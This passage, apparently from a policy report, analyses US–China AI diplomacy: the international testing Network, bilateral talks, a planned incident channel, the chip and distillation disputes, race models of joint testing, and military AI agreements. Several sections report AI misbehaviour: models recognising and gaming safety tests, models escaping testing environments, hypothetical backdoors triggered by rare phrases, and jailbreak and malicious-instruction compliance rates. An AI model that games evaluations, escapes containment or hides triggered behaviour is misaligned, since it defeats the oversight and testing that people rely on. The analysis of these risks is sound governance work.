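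A more immediate problem is that the US government might well leave a Network that included China. It voted against a UN panel that only writes reports, and in 2026 it briefly asked American companies to keep new models from Britain. If it left, the other members would gain China's testers but lose the country that is home to most of the leading developers. Full membership for China therefore looks unwise at present, even for governments that would like better relations with it.

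The two sides could get some of the benefit of joint testing while China stays outside the Network. The Network's first exercise used public questions and a model that anyone can download, so a Chinese institute could run a similar exercise in parallel, publish its scores and settings, and discuss any differences with the Network afterwards. Neither side would have to reveal anything secret, so neither would learn much about the other's unreleased models. Individual members can also work with China directly, as France did when the two countries issued a joint declaration on AI in May 2024.

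### China's alternative

In July 2025, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies. The proposal appealed to developing countries that want access to AI as much as they want rules for it.

China would probably have wanted an organization of this kind even without the Network, as the Chinese government had set out its own plan for global AI governance in October 2023, before the Network existed. The timing is partly consistent with a reply to the Network, since China made the proposal eight months after the Network's first meeting.

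The new organization has no record of testing models or settling disputes. The United States is unlikely to join while President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If the Network and the Chinese organization both grow, governments could get two sets of advice on how to test a model. That would not matter much until a government used its side's method to ban the other side's products.

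### Scientists from both sides

Some bodies still bring Chinese and American experts together, mostly by asking little of their governments.

The advisory panel for the first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, included nominees of the United States and China. The second edition's panel had no American nominee, but the scientific link continued because American researchers still helped write the report.

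The UN's scientific panel is in a similar position, with American members but no support from the American government. The panel will have another audience at the second Global Dialogue, which the UN plans to hold in New York in 2027.

The *Singapore Consensus* lists research priorities from an April 2025 meeting in Singapore of more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and China's Tsinghua University. They sorted AI safety research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and keeping control of systems after their release. They also looked for work that competitors could share because all would benefit, such as better ways to measure risk. The meeting did not create an organization, and the list is not binding.

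Such contacts were still active at the end of 2026. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who had helped plan the Singapore meeting, moderated a forum in Hong Kong shortly after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for more caution in developing AI. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that the Chinese experts there opposed a general slowdown but favoured working with the United States on safety risks. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested borrowing safety standards and compulsory incident reports from civil aviation.

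According to Peter Haas's theory of expert communities, such contacts can help governments discover a common interest, but only if politicians listen to the experts. The American government withdrew from one of these bodies and voted against another, which suggests that it has little interest in their advice.

### From Geneva to Beijing

Direct talks avoid the question of which countries may join which bodies. President Biden and President Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold such talks, and US and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

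The two sides wanted to discuss different things. The Americans raised the risks of advanced AI and China's misuse of it, and had said in advance that they would not negotiate over their technology restrictions. The Chinese side objected to those restrictions and wanted the UN to be the main forum for AI governance. The Chinese delegation's leader was the foreign ministry's head of North American affairs, not an AI specialist. On 14 May, the day of the meeting, the US government also announced higher tariffs on Chinese semiconductors and electric cars. The meeting produced no joint statement, and no second round followed before Biden left office.

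The US and Chinese presidents did reach one understanding when they met in Lima in November 2024. Both governments' accounts affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was easy to accept because neither side had proposed otherwise, but it put a shared position in writing. It did not ease the chip dispute. About two weeks later, the United States restricted sales of advanced memory chips to China and added 140 organizations, most of them Chinese, to the Entity List. China then banned exports to the United States of several metals used in electronics.

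Official AI talks did not return until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and accounts differ on what he and Xi agreed there. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports an agreement to launch new talks. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) says the leaders discussed an official dialogue but did not formalize it. The second account fits later events better, because four months passed before officials held the first session.

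### The September agreement

The talks moved to a different channel in September 2026. Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US treasury secretary Scott Bessent led the first session in New York as part of their regular trade negotiations, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The Americans proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

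Trump and Xi approved the idea during Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical. They establish a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. However, the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese government wrote "AI".

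The difference in name is probably harmless, but the lack of detail is more serious. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the public statements do not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents the two sides should report, or what would happen after a warning.

Suppose an AI agent from a Chinese company gets into an American port's computers at 2 a.m. Washington time. The Chinese official on duty must first hear about it from the company, then decide whether it is serious enough to report and find the right American to tell. If the rules don't settle these points in advance, the official may do nothing, since reporting an accident could embarrass the government and staying silent is easier to excuse.

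The two countries have a poor record with emergency calls. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Both times, the governments had phone lines, but Chinese officials were unwilling to answer.

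Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a state-media account, suggested an agenda for the November talks that would fill some of the gaps. The two sides would decide which risks count as major, which incidents they must report and how quickly, and how to deal with a failure to report. They would also bring more countries into the discussion. That agenda is more demanding than anything the Network asks of its members.

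Bessent described the American agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before launch and how they keep people in control of the technology. China's summary of the September agreement had not mentioned testing, so the clearest overlap between the two agendas was the incident channel.

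An exchange of testing practices would come closest to substituting for a Chinese seat in the Network. It is unclear how far such an exchange could go, because the US government is unlikely to tell Chinese testers what it does not tell its allies. The two sides could reasonably start by discussing published methods, since a tester who has read a method may still misunderstand how others use it.

### What happened in November?

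Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation. VOA found no such agreement in the written statements from the talks. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned keeping AI under human control but not limits on military systems. The understanding is therefore weaker as a public commitment than the 2024 one on nuclear weapons.

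UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed a separate session for the AI dialogue on the 27th, and that officials were preparing the agenda and list of participants. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that later talks cover what developers should have to do before they release a system.

By 5 December, however, neither government appears to have published a result or confirmed that the session took place. It may have happened quietly, or the two sides may have postponed it. In September, China's commerce ministry announced the first session within days. Without a public outcome, the second round is not evidence that the talks are making progress.

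### The disputes that went on meanwhile

The US and Chinese governments were also taking action against each other's AI industries throughout the autumn.

| Date in 2026 | Talks | Disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | None | US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of copying American models |
| 20–25 September | First AI dialogue; presidents agree on an incident channel | None new |
| 16 October | None | China proposes export controls on AI technologies |
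| 10 November | Bessent expects an exchange of testing practices | None new |
| 16–19 November | Presidents meet in Shenzhen | US announces new chip rule, which takes effect on the 19th |
| 27 November | Reported date of the second dialogue | None new |
| 1–4 December | None | China protests against American restrictions |

#### Distillation

Distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another, is common and often legitimate, but American companies accuse Chinese ones of distilling their models without permission. In September, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six companies of "malicious campaigns" and said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless.

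Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation, and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu among the developers responsible. Moonshot had already denied that distillation explained the performance of its Kimi K3 model, attributing it to changes in the model's design (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*).

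Shared technical work could more plausibly narrow this dispute than any of the autumn's others. Independent experts could examine the companies' records and judge whether they point to Moonshot. But Anthropic would have to reveal how it detects distillation, which would help the next company avoid detection. This is a commercial version of Fearon's problem, because giving the best proof of an advantage would undermine it. The two governments might also disagree about whether distillation is theft.

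#### Chips

For several years, Chinese companies got round American export controls by renting advanced chips in data centres abroad. The November rule requires licences for many of these arrangements. Some operators already providing such services must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and the Commerce Department will consider each request individually, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

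The Business Times' sources expect the gap between Moonshot's major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if the company loses all its overseas computing. Other companies are less exposed. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA that many developers combine Nvidia's chips with Chinese ones.

No agreement about testing would have prevented this rule, because its purpose is to limit what Chinese companies can build. A reliable joint test might even have strengthened the case for it by confirming how close Chinese models were to American ones.

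#### China's own controls

China's draft export controls came three weeks after Xi's visit to Washington. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, from AsiaOne, reports that they cover 23 technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*, from Gulf News, notes that the targets include tools capable of hacking.

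The draft is milder than the American rule. It exempts technology that is already public and would not stop foreigners from using Chinese models through a website or app. China's commerce ministry said one aim of the draft is to prevent misuse. Still, the draft would give the Chinese government a legal way to withhold AI from other countries, as the United States already does with chips.

### Did the talks restrain anyone?

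The talks probably did not stop any of these measures. The clearest evidence is the chip rule, which Bessent's own department, the Treasury, drafted with the National Security Council, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*. Bessent was therefore responsible for both the American side of the AI dialogue and the most damaging measure of the autumn, which took effect on the day the two presidents met.

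After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent argued that keeping humans in charge of military operations had "nothing to do with competition" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). On this view, the talks are meant to continue without limiting the chip controls.

Sanctions followed a similar course. In July, SiliconANGLE ran the headline *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). By 1 December, China's commerce ministry had complained that the Treasury had sanctioned Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets (Global Times, *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*).

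There is one sign that diplomacy delayed US export controls. Several US departments suspected Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia, of diverting chips to China and wanted to put it on the Entity List. Trump said that Lutnick may have held up the decision to avoid a clash with China. If so, that was restraint, but it concerned relations with China in general, not the AI dialogue, and it didn't last. After a scandal linked Nvidia's chief executive to a former Megaspeed manager, the US government brought in the new controls within weeks.

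The disputes also did less damage to the talks than one might have expected. China had cancelled naval consultations in 2022 over a visit to Taiwan, and in July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to the island. This time it protested against the chip rule but still received Trump in Shenzhen. China had other reasons to keep the summit, which it was hosting for the whole region. The two countries also have a trade truce to protect, which runs until 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

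#### How the two sides see it

American supporters of the talks mostly make modest claims for them. Chow reports that former officials think the talks give Washington useful insight into China's progress and weaknesses. This argument from self-interest is close to Fearon's reasoning about private information. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future. He thinks Trump is willing to allow the talks because he is confident that the United States is ahead (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). If Chan is right about Trump's reasons, American support for the talks could weaken as China catches up, just when they become more necessary.

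When Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel, Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Chinese experts are often more hopeful about the channel than about the rest of the relationship. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel requires the two governments only to recognize that they are both vulnerable, not to trust each other first. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the September summit's emphasis on working-level contact as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

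China's official complaint is that the United States calls for cooperation while restricting technology exports. China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) made this objection a few days before the Shenzhen summit, though it supported the dialogue. In early December, the foreign ministry warned against a "technological iron curtain".

Hardly anyone on either side expects the dialogue to end the competition, but they disagree about whether the competition makes the dialogue dishonest. Bessent thinks a country can restrict a rival's access to chips and still want to avoid accidents with it. The Chinese government sees the chip restrictions as the main AI dispute, so it thinks talks that leave them out skip the most important subject. The two governments had the same disagreement in Geneva in 2024, and the new talks have got further mainly by setting it aside.

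### Can talks replace a seat?

The bilateral talks and the Network serve different purposes. The Network has shared methods and three joint exercises, but it has no incident channel, and its testers have little influence over their governments' decisions. The talks have produced a promise of an incident channel and are led by people who can impose or lift sanctions, but the two countries have not tested any models together.

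Powerful people lead the talks, an advantage most technical bodies lack. Chinese officials with a complaint about the chip rule can take it straight to the man whose department wrote it. But the AI dialogue now depends on the trade negotiations. If the truce ends badly in January, the incident channel could end too, just when each side is most ready to suspect the other. The American and Soviet navies kept up their annual reviews in the early 1980s partly because those meetings were only about ships.

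US–China talks also leave out other countries and private companies. An American agent broke into an Australian government portal in June 2026, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia. Private companies run most of the systems that could cause an incident, and Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, pointed out to Lim and Kok that these companies are missing from the US–China arrangement.

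However, a working channel between the US and China would do more than a Chinese seat in the Network to reduce the danger that one side mistakes an accident for an attack. The two governments can test their channel before an accident happens. The operators of the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 sent each other test messages every hour, so each side knew that someone would answer.

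## Can joint testing make relations worse?

Testing an AI model with a rival could damage relations by leaking secrets, a risk that hourly test messages on a hotline don't carry. Joint testing might also speed up a race between the two countries, give one government material for accusations against the other, or lead both to trust a model that later does harm. American and Chinese institutes have not run a test together, so the evidence comes from risk assessments, mathematical models and tests that other governments have run on Chinese AI models.

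### Leaks

As mentioned earlier, joint work could advance dangerous capabilities, expose secrets or let a partner plant a backdoor. Bucknall and colleagues add that it could also help the rival more than it helps the country that is ahead. They judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification research and shared protocols, the two areas they favour, than on evaluations and infrastructure, such as shared computing power. An inspector only checks a known claim, such as the number of chips in a building, whereas a tester who evaluates a model is trying to discover something new and can't know in advance whether a rival should see it.

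Inspectors who enter a data centre to verify compliance could learn about its security systems, and a partner could build a flaw into the inspection tools and use it later to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these tools in public and paying people who find flaws in them.

A test of whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon can itself contain secrets. An institute's experts have to decide which steps would stop most people, write questions about those steps and prepare correct answers for marking. Anyone who reads the test learns which steps the experts consider hard, and the answers might help with them. The choice of questions may also reveal which threats a government knows about.

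Testing an AI system's ability to hack raises a similar problem. A realistic test might include a software flaw that nobody has fixed yet. Bucknall and colleagues add that, to estimate the danger to a country's digital infrastructure, researchers may need detailed knowledge of it that would also be useful to an attacker.

The best answer is to leave such tests out. Each country can keep its weapons questions private and work with the other on public material. General testing software is also fairly safe to share. Bucknall and colleagues think Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, which the Network used in its first exercise, probably expose no national secrets. American and Chinese researchers already work together a good deal, and China has been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017.

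Developers can train their models on public tests, deliberately or by accident, which makes the scores overstate what the models can do. The tests that governments can most easily share are therefore often the least trustworthy. Joint testing that leaves out weapons-related tests also fails to measure the abilities that would matter most in a crisis.

### Could knowing a rival's strength speed up a race?

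In the bargaining model described earlier, two states are less likely to fight when they learn more about each other's strength. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, reaches a less comforting result about AI races. It compares three situations, also set out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021): competitors know nothing about anyone's capability, know only their own, or know everyone's.

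In a version with two laboratories, each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a laboratory down, so the one with the higher capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. A laboratory gets 1 if it wins safely, and both get 0 if there is a disaster.

Suppose losing the race is also worth 0, A's capability is 1.5 and B's is 1.3, and both know this. If A chose a safety level of 0.5, it would have 1.0 of its capability left. B would then choose a level just under 0.3 and win, because a 30% chance of winning safely is better than nothing. A can be sure of winning only if it keeps its safety level just under 0.2, which is its lead over B. The chance of a disaster is then about 80%.

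A can take more care if B minds losing less. Let losing to a safe winner be worth 1 − *e*, let *s* be A's safety level and let *L* be its lead. B gets *s*(1 − *e*) by staying behind and about *s* − *L* by undercutting A, so it stays behind as long as

*s* ≤ *L*/*e*

The table gives the average risk of disaster in two versions of the model. Each laboratory's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range.

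| What each laboratory knows | Losing is worth 0; capabilities from 0 to 2 | Losing to a safe winner is worth 0.5; capabilities from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 56% |
| Both | 42% | 42% |

In both versions, the risk is lowest when laboratories have no idea where they stand, because they then gain too little from cutting a bit of safety. But real laboratories already know roughly how good their own models are. A joint test would move them from the second row to the third, which raises the risk in one version and lowers it in the other.

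A laboratory that learns it is far ahead can take more precautions, while one that learns the race is close takes fewer. Which effect is larger depends on how much the laboratories mind losing and how far apart they are likely to be. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager also find conditions under which information lowers the risk.

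These laboratories each choose once and never see what the other does next. In newer models they can respond to each other, and information looks more useful. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers firms whose risk of disaster is high relative to their profits. Each would stop if its rivals stopped. If the firms cannot monitor one another well, they enter a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the others will give up first.

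*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds a delay between the moment a firm develops a capability and the moment its rivals can observe it. A longer delay makes it more tempting for a firm to break an agreement on pace, because the firm can build a bigger lead before anyone can react. Testing could shorten that delay only if it covered unreleased models.

Ranking countries poses a more direct danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led players to develop AI unsafely. Governments are not players in an idealized game, but a minister who learned that the country was behind might well ask its developers to hurry.

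Joint tests of public models probably add little to this pressure, since anyone can already compare those models and private firms publish rankings. Joint tests of secret models are more worrying, because a government that discovered its rival was only a few weeks behind might cut corners. But secret models are also the ones for which better monitoring would help most.

### When test results become accusations

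The American institute, CAISI, evaluates Chinese models because this is one of its tasks under President Trump's AI Action Plan. Another is to assess the state of international AI competition, so a Chinese developer could reasonably think that a competitor is examining its models.

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, its first of a Chinese developer, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model did better on almost all of them. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

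CAISI also wrote that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives the rates as 5% of answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models. The gap in English was therefore only a few percentage points.

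The jailbreaking result is more useful between rival states than the narratives result, because the gap is very large and a tester in any country can download DeepSeek's models and try to reproduce the result. The narratives result depends on whose account of events the graders treat as accurate, and the two governments would not agree on that.

CAISI's full report on DeepSeek called its findings preliminary and acknowledged limitations in its methods, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, left out such caveats when he presented the report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes a reaction that the evaluation confirmed "what people have long warned".

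Later reports were more matter-of-fact in tone. In December 2025, CAISI called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when it was asked in Chinese, compared with 7% in English.

In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was roughly level with models only two months old. CAISI tried to be fair by choosing its nine benchmarks before it saw the results and by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. It found that V4 was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks.

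Both sets of figures may be accurate, because the gap between the models depended heavily on the test. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On an unpublished software test that CAISI built, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. An unpublished test is harder to game, but DeepSeek cannot check it.

Outsiders also disagreed about whether the gap between American and Chinese models is growing. CAISI's chart shows it widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites an independent index on which it has stayed roughly constant.

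#### What China has said

The Chinese government does not appear to have replied directly to any of these scores, but its foreign ministry has objected to related restrictions and accusations. When the US Commerce Department reportedly banned DeepSeek from staff devices in March 2025, months before CAISI's first report, a ministry spokesperson opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" (Global Times, *US Commerce dept reportedly mulls DeepSeek ban*, 2025).

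In *China says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'*, Gokce (2026) reports that a Chinese spokesperson made a similar objection to "politicizing and instrumentalizing" technology on 23 July 2026. The spokesperson was responding to an accusation of distillation that a White House official had made the day before, not to the joint assessment of Kimi K3 that the American and British institutes published on 23 July.

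Unofficial reactions are blunter. The Chinese magazine *Wenhua Zongheng* (2026) printed a translation of an American assessment of the risks from Chinese AI. In the preface, the magazine told readers that the alleged security threats ultimately served to persuade the US government to suppress China. Well-designed benchmarks will not change the mind of a reader who believes this.

#### One signature or two

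The assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, is an example of a test result signed by two governments, the UK and the US. It covered only the model's hacking abilities (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a public test built from 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. The previous best Chinese model scored 24%, and the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

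The institutes also asked Kimi K3 to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It got as far as step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes warned that the network had no active defenders, and that they had based their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

The joint report contains no boast about American dominance and no measure of party narratives. Its milder tone may have come from a change in Washington rather than from the partnership with Britain, which also has to approve the wording. CAISI's own report in May was just as plain, and Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' China committee, complained in a letter that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on Chinese propaganda.

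Joint authorship also didn't stop a politician from using the result. Three weeks after publication, Khanna quoted the finding that Kimi K3's safeguards had not prevented the model from attempting cyberattacks, and asked Lutnick how he would stop Chinese models from causing incidents. The testers had switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure the models' full abilities, so the report cannot show how much better those safeguards would have done. A Chinese co-author would probably have pointed this out.

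British participation is unlikely to make the result more convincing in Beijing, since Britain is an American ally. If Chinese testers had taken part, they could have objected to unfair comparisons before publication, but they might also have blocked an accurate result that embarrassed a Chinese company.

Governments that refuse to test together can still test foreign models alone, and China may soon do more of this. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led test for problems such as data leaks and invented answers. If Chinese officials used it to test American models, each country would have its own scores to quote against the other. The two governments could reduce the harm by agreeing to show each other draft results and to publish any reply alongside the results, though a government that wanted a dispute could still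 quote the worst score.

### When a passed test gives false assurance

A model can pass a test and still be dangerous, most simply because testers can only try a limited number of requests. If a model behaves safely in all of 1,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. With a million uses a day, that would mean up to about 3,000 failures. Even this calculation assumes that the trials resemble ordinary use.

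A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. Running more tests of the same kind would not solve this problem.

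The model people use may not be the one that passed the test. A developer can update a model afterward, and anyone can alter a downloadable one. A hostile developer could also train a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a rare phrase, which testers would be unlikely to type.

Even if a Chinese model passed a joint test, the result would do little to reassure some American politicians. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a finding that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". An official who accepts this finding has a reason to distrust even a good result.

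If an AI model fails after passing a joint test, the failure could harm relations more than if the model had never been tested. Suppose state B believes there is an 80% chance that state A is an honest partner. B expects a model that passed the test to fail later 5% of the time if A is honest and 40% if A is dishonest. If the model then fails, B should lower its estimate of the chance that A is honest from 80% to 33%. B may decide that A cheated on the test, even if the test was just weak.

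The testers could limit the damage by admitting how weak the test was. If they had persuaded B beforehand that even honest partners' models fail 20% of the time after passing, the same failure would lower B's estimate only to 67%. Ministers will dislike announcing a joint test with a 20% error rate, but it is better for them to hear the figure before an accident.

Both countries could realistically face such failures, since both Chinese and American models escaped their testing environments in the summer of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*.

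### What can rivals share?

Rivals can share most methods at little risk. Rules like the Network's on test settings, graders and uncertainty reveal nothing about weapons, and neither does a common format for reports. Both countries already have commitments to compare. Developers in several countries have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and several leading Chinese developers have signed voluntary commitments released by a think tank under China's industry ministry.

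It may be most useful for states to agree first on what counts as an AI incident. Suppose state A reports an escaped AI agent only if it does damage, while state B reports every escape. An agent escapes in A but does no damage, so A doesn't report it. When B finds out, it thinks A hid the incident, although A followed its own rule. Bucknall and colleagues say that a protocol should specify how serious an incident must be to require a report, what information to include and who should receive it. The two governments could settle all of this without describing any particular model.

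States could also agree on standards for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, as they have done for cryptography. Each laboratory would keep its own security arrangements private. Setting security standards can still become political, as it did with WAPI, China's wireless security standard, though Bucknall and colleagues consider Chinese misuse of standards-setting uncommon.

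If a government announces that a model failed its biological weapons test but keeps the questions secret, a rival has to take its word for the result. The announcement would still be worth making if the model were dangerous to everyone, since the rival could run its own secret test and check whether it got the same result.

States should not share the questions and answers in those tests, unfixed software flaws, or detailed plans of power or telephone networks. They probably should not share unreleased models either, at least for now. Joint testing would be most informative before a model's release, but a foreign tester could also learn from the model how to catch up.

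## Can these bodies reach military AI, and what powers would they need?

Governments guard their military AI systems more closely than companies guard unreleased models, and they have kept those systems out of most AI laws and international bodies. These bodies are therefore least equipped to handle disputes over military AI, which are the most likely to lead to violence.

### Where the rules stop

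The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. A company that sells drone software only to armed forces does not have to comply with the Act, but it does if it also sells the software to farmers. CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the Act, so those standards leave out the same systems.

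The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the EU, Britain and the United States signed in 2024, does not cover national defence. The UN General Assembly limited its scientific panel and its Global Dialogue to non-military AI. The Network's mission statement does not exclude military AI, but all three of its joint exercises used commercial or downloadable models. NATO has military standards, which help allies use one another's equipment but do not improve relations with Russia.

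The AI Act's preamble says the law excludes military AI because national security is the responsibility of each EU country and international law is a better framework for regulating the use of force. Secrecy is probably a stronger reason. An army that reveals when its target-recognition software fails shows its enemies how to fool it. Governments also fear accepting a limit that a rival ignores.

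The exclusion of military AI may have made the civilian bodies possible, since a government will more readily let its testers meet foreign ones if nobody will ask about weapons. The exclusion is also incomplete, because the Network's hacking tests measured an ability that armed forces want, and a defence ministry can buy a model that a civilian institute has tested. But the ministry might then retrain the model, remove its safeguards and connect it to secret data, after which nobody could learn much about it from the civilian results.

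### What governments have agreed instead

Governments' discussions of military AI used to focus mainly on autonomous weapons. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, governments have paid more attention to other military uses since 2023. Two voluntary efforts began that year.

#### The American declaration

The United States published a declaration on military AI in February 2023 and revised it that November. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) reproduces the revised text. States that endorse it agree that they should review the legality of their systems, train the people who use them, test the systems throughout their working lives, and be able to switch off any system that behaves in unintended ways. The February version also covered human control over nuclear weapons, but the revised one does not.

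By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed the declaration on responsible military use of AI, and they planned three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). China had not endorsed it. The declaration is not legally binding and gives no state a right to check another. Its transparency measure, for example, only calls for a country's own defence staff to be able to audit its systems, so a rival has to take the results on trust.

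#### The summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), each of which has produced a voluntary document. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) traces how support for these documents has changed.

| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
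| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at first, later 45 | No | No |

The 2026 REAIM text is more practical than one might expect from a summit. It recommends testing each system for defined uses, keeping records that investigators can follow, and setting up ways to report incidents, though only within each country. Between countries, it suggests voluntary steps such as joint exercises, visits to facilities where national security allows, and "considering" arrangements for communication in a crisis.

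The list of endorsements in the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) shows how little these steps can do for hostile pairs of states. It includes Ukraine but not Russia, South Korea but not North Korea, and Pakistan but not India. Greece and Turkey are a rare pair of rivals that both endorsed it. Of the Network's member countries, all eight besides the United States endorsed it.

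Some support was lost for reasons unrelated to AI. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that tension between the United States and its European allies made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions fears that the United States would annex Greenland. Here a dispute between states weakened a cooperative project, whereas supporters of such projects hope that cooperation will reduce disputes.

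#### The UN weapons talks

Autonomous weapons "select and apply force to targets without human intervention", according to the International Committee of the Red Cross paper *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*. Governments have discussed these weapons for 13 years under a UN convention on conventional weapons, where decisions require consensus.

In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text that describes lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). ThePrint reported that an earlier draft had proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control" over them. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia, the United States and others for weakening the result. The final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability,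 explainability or traceability.

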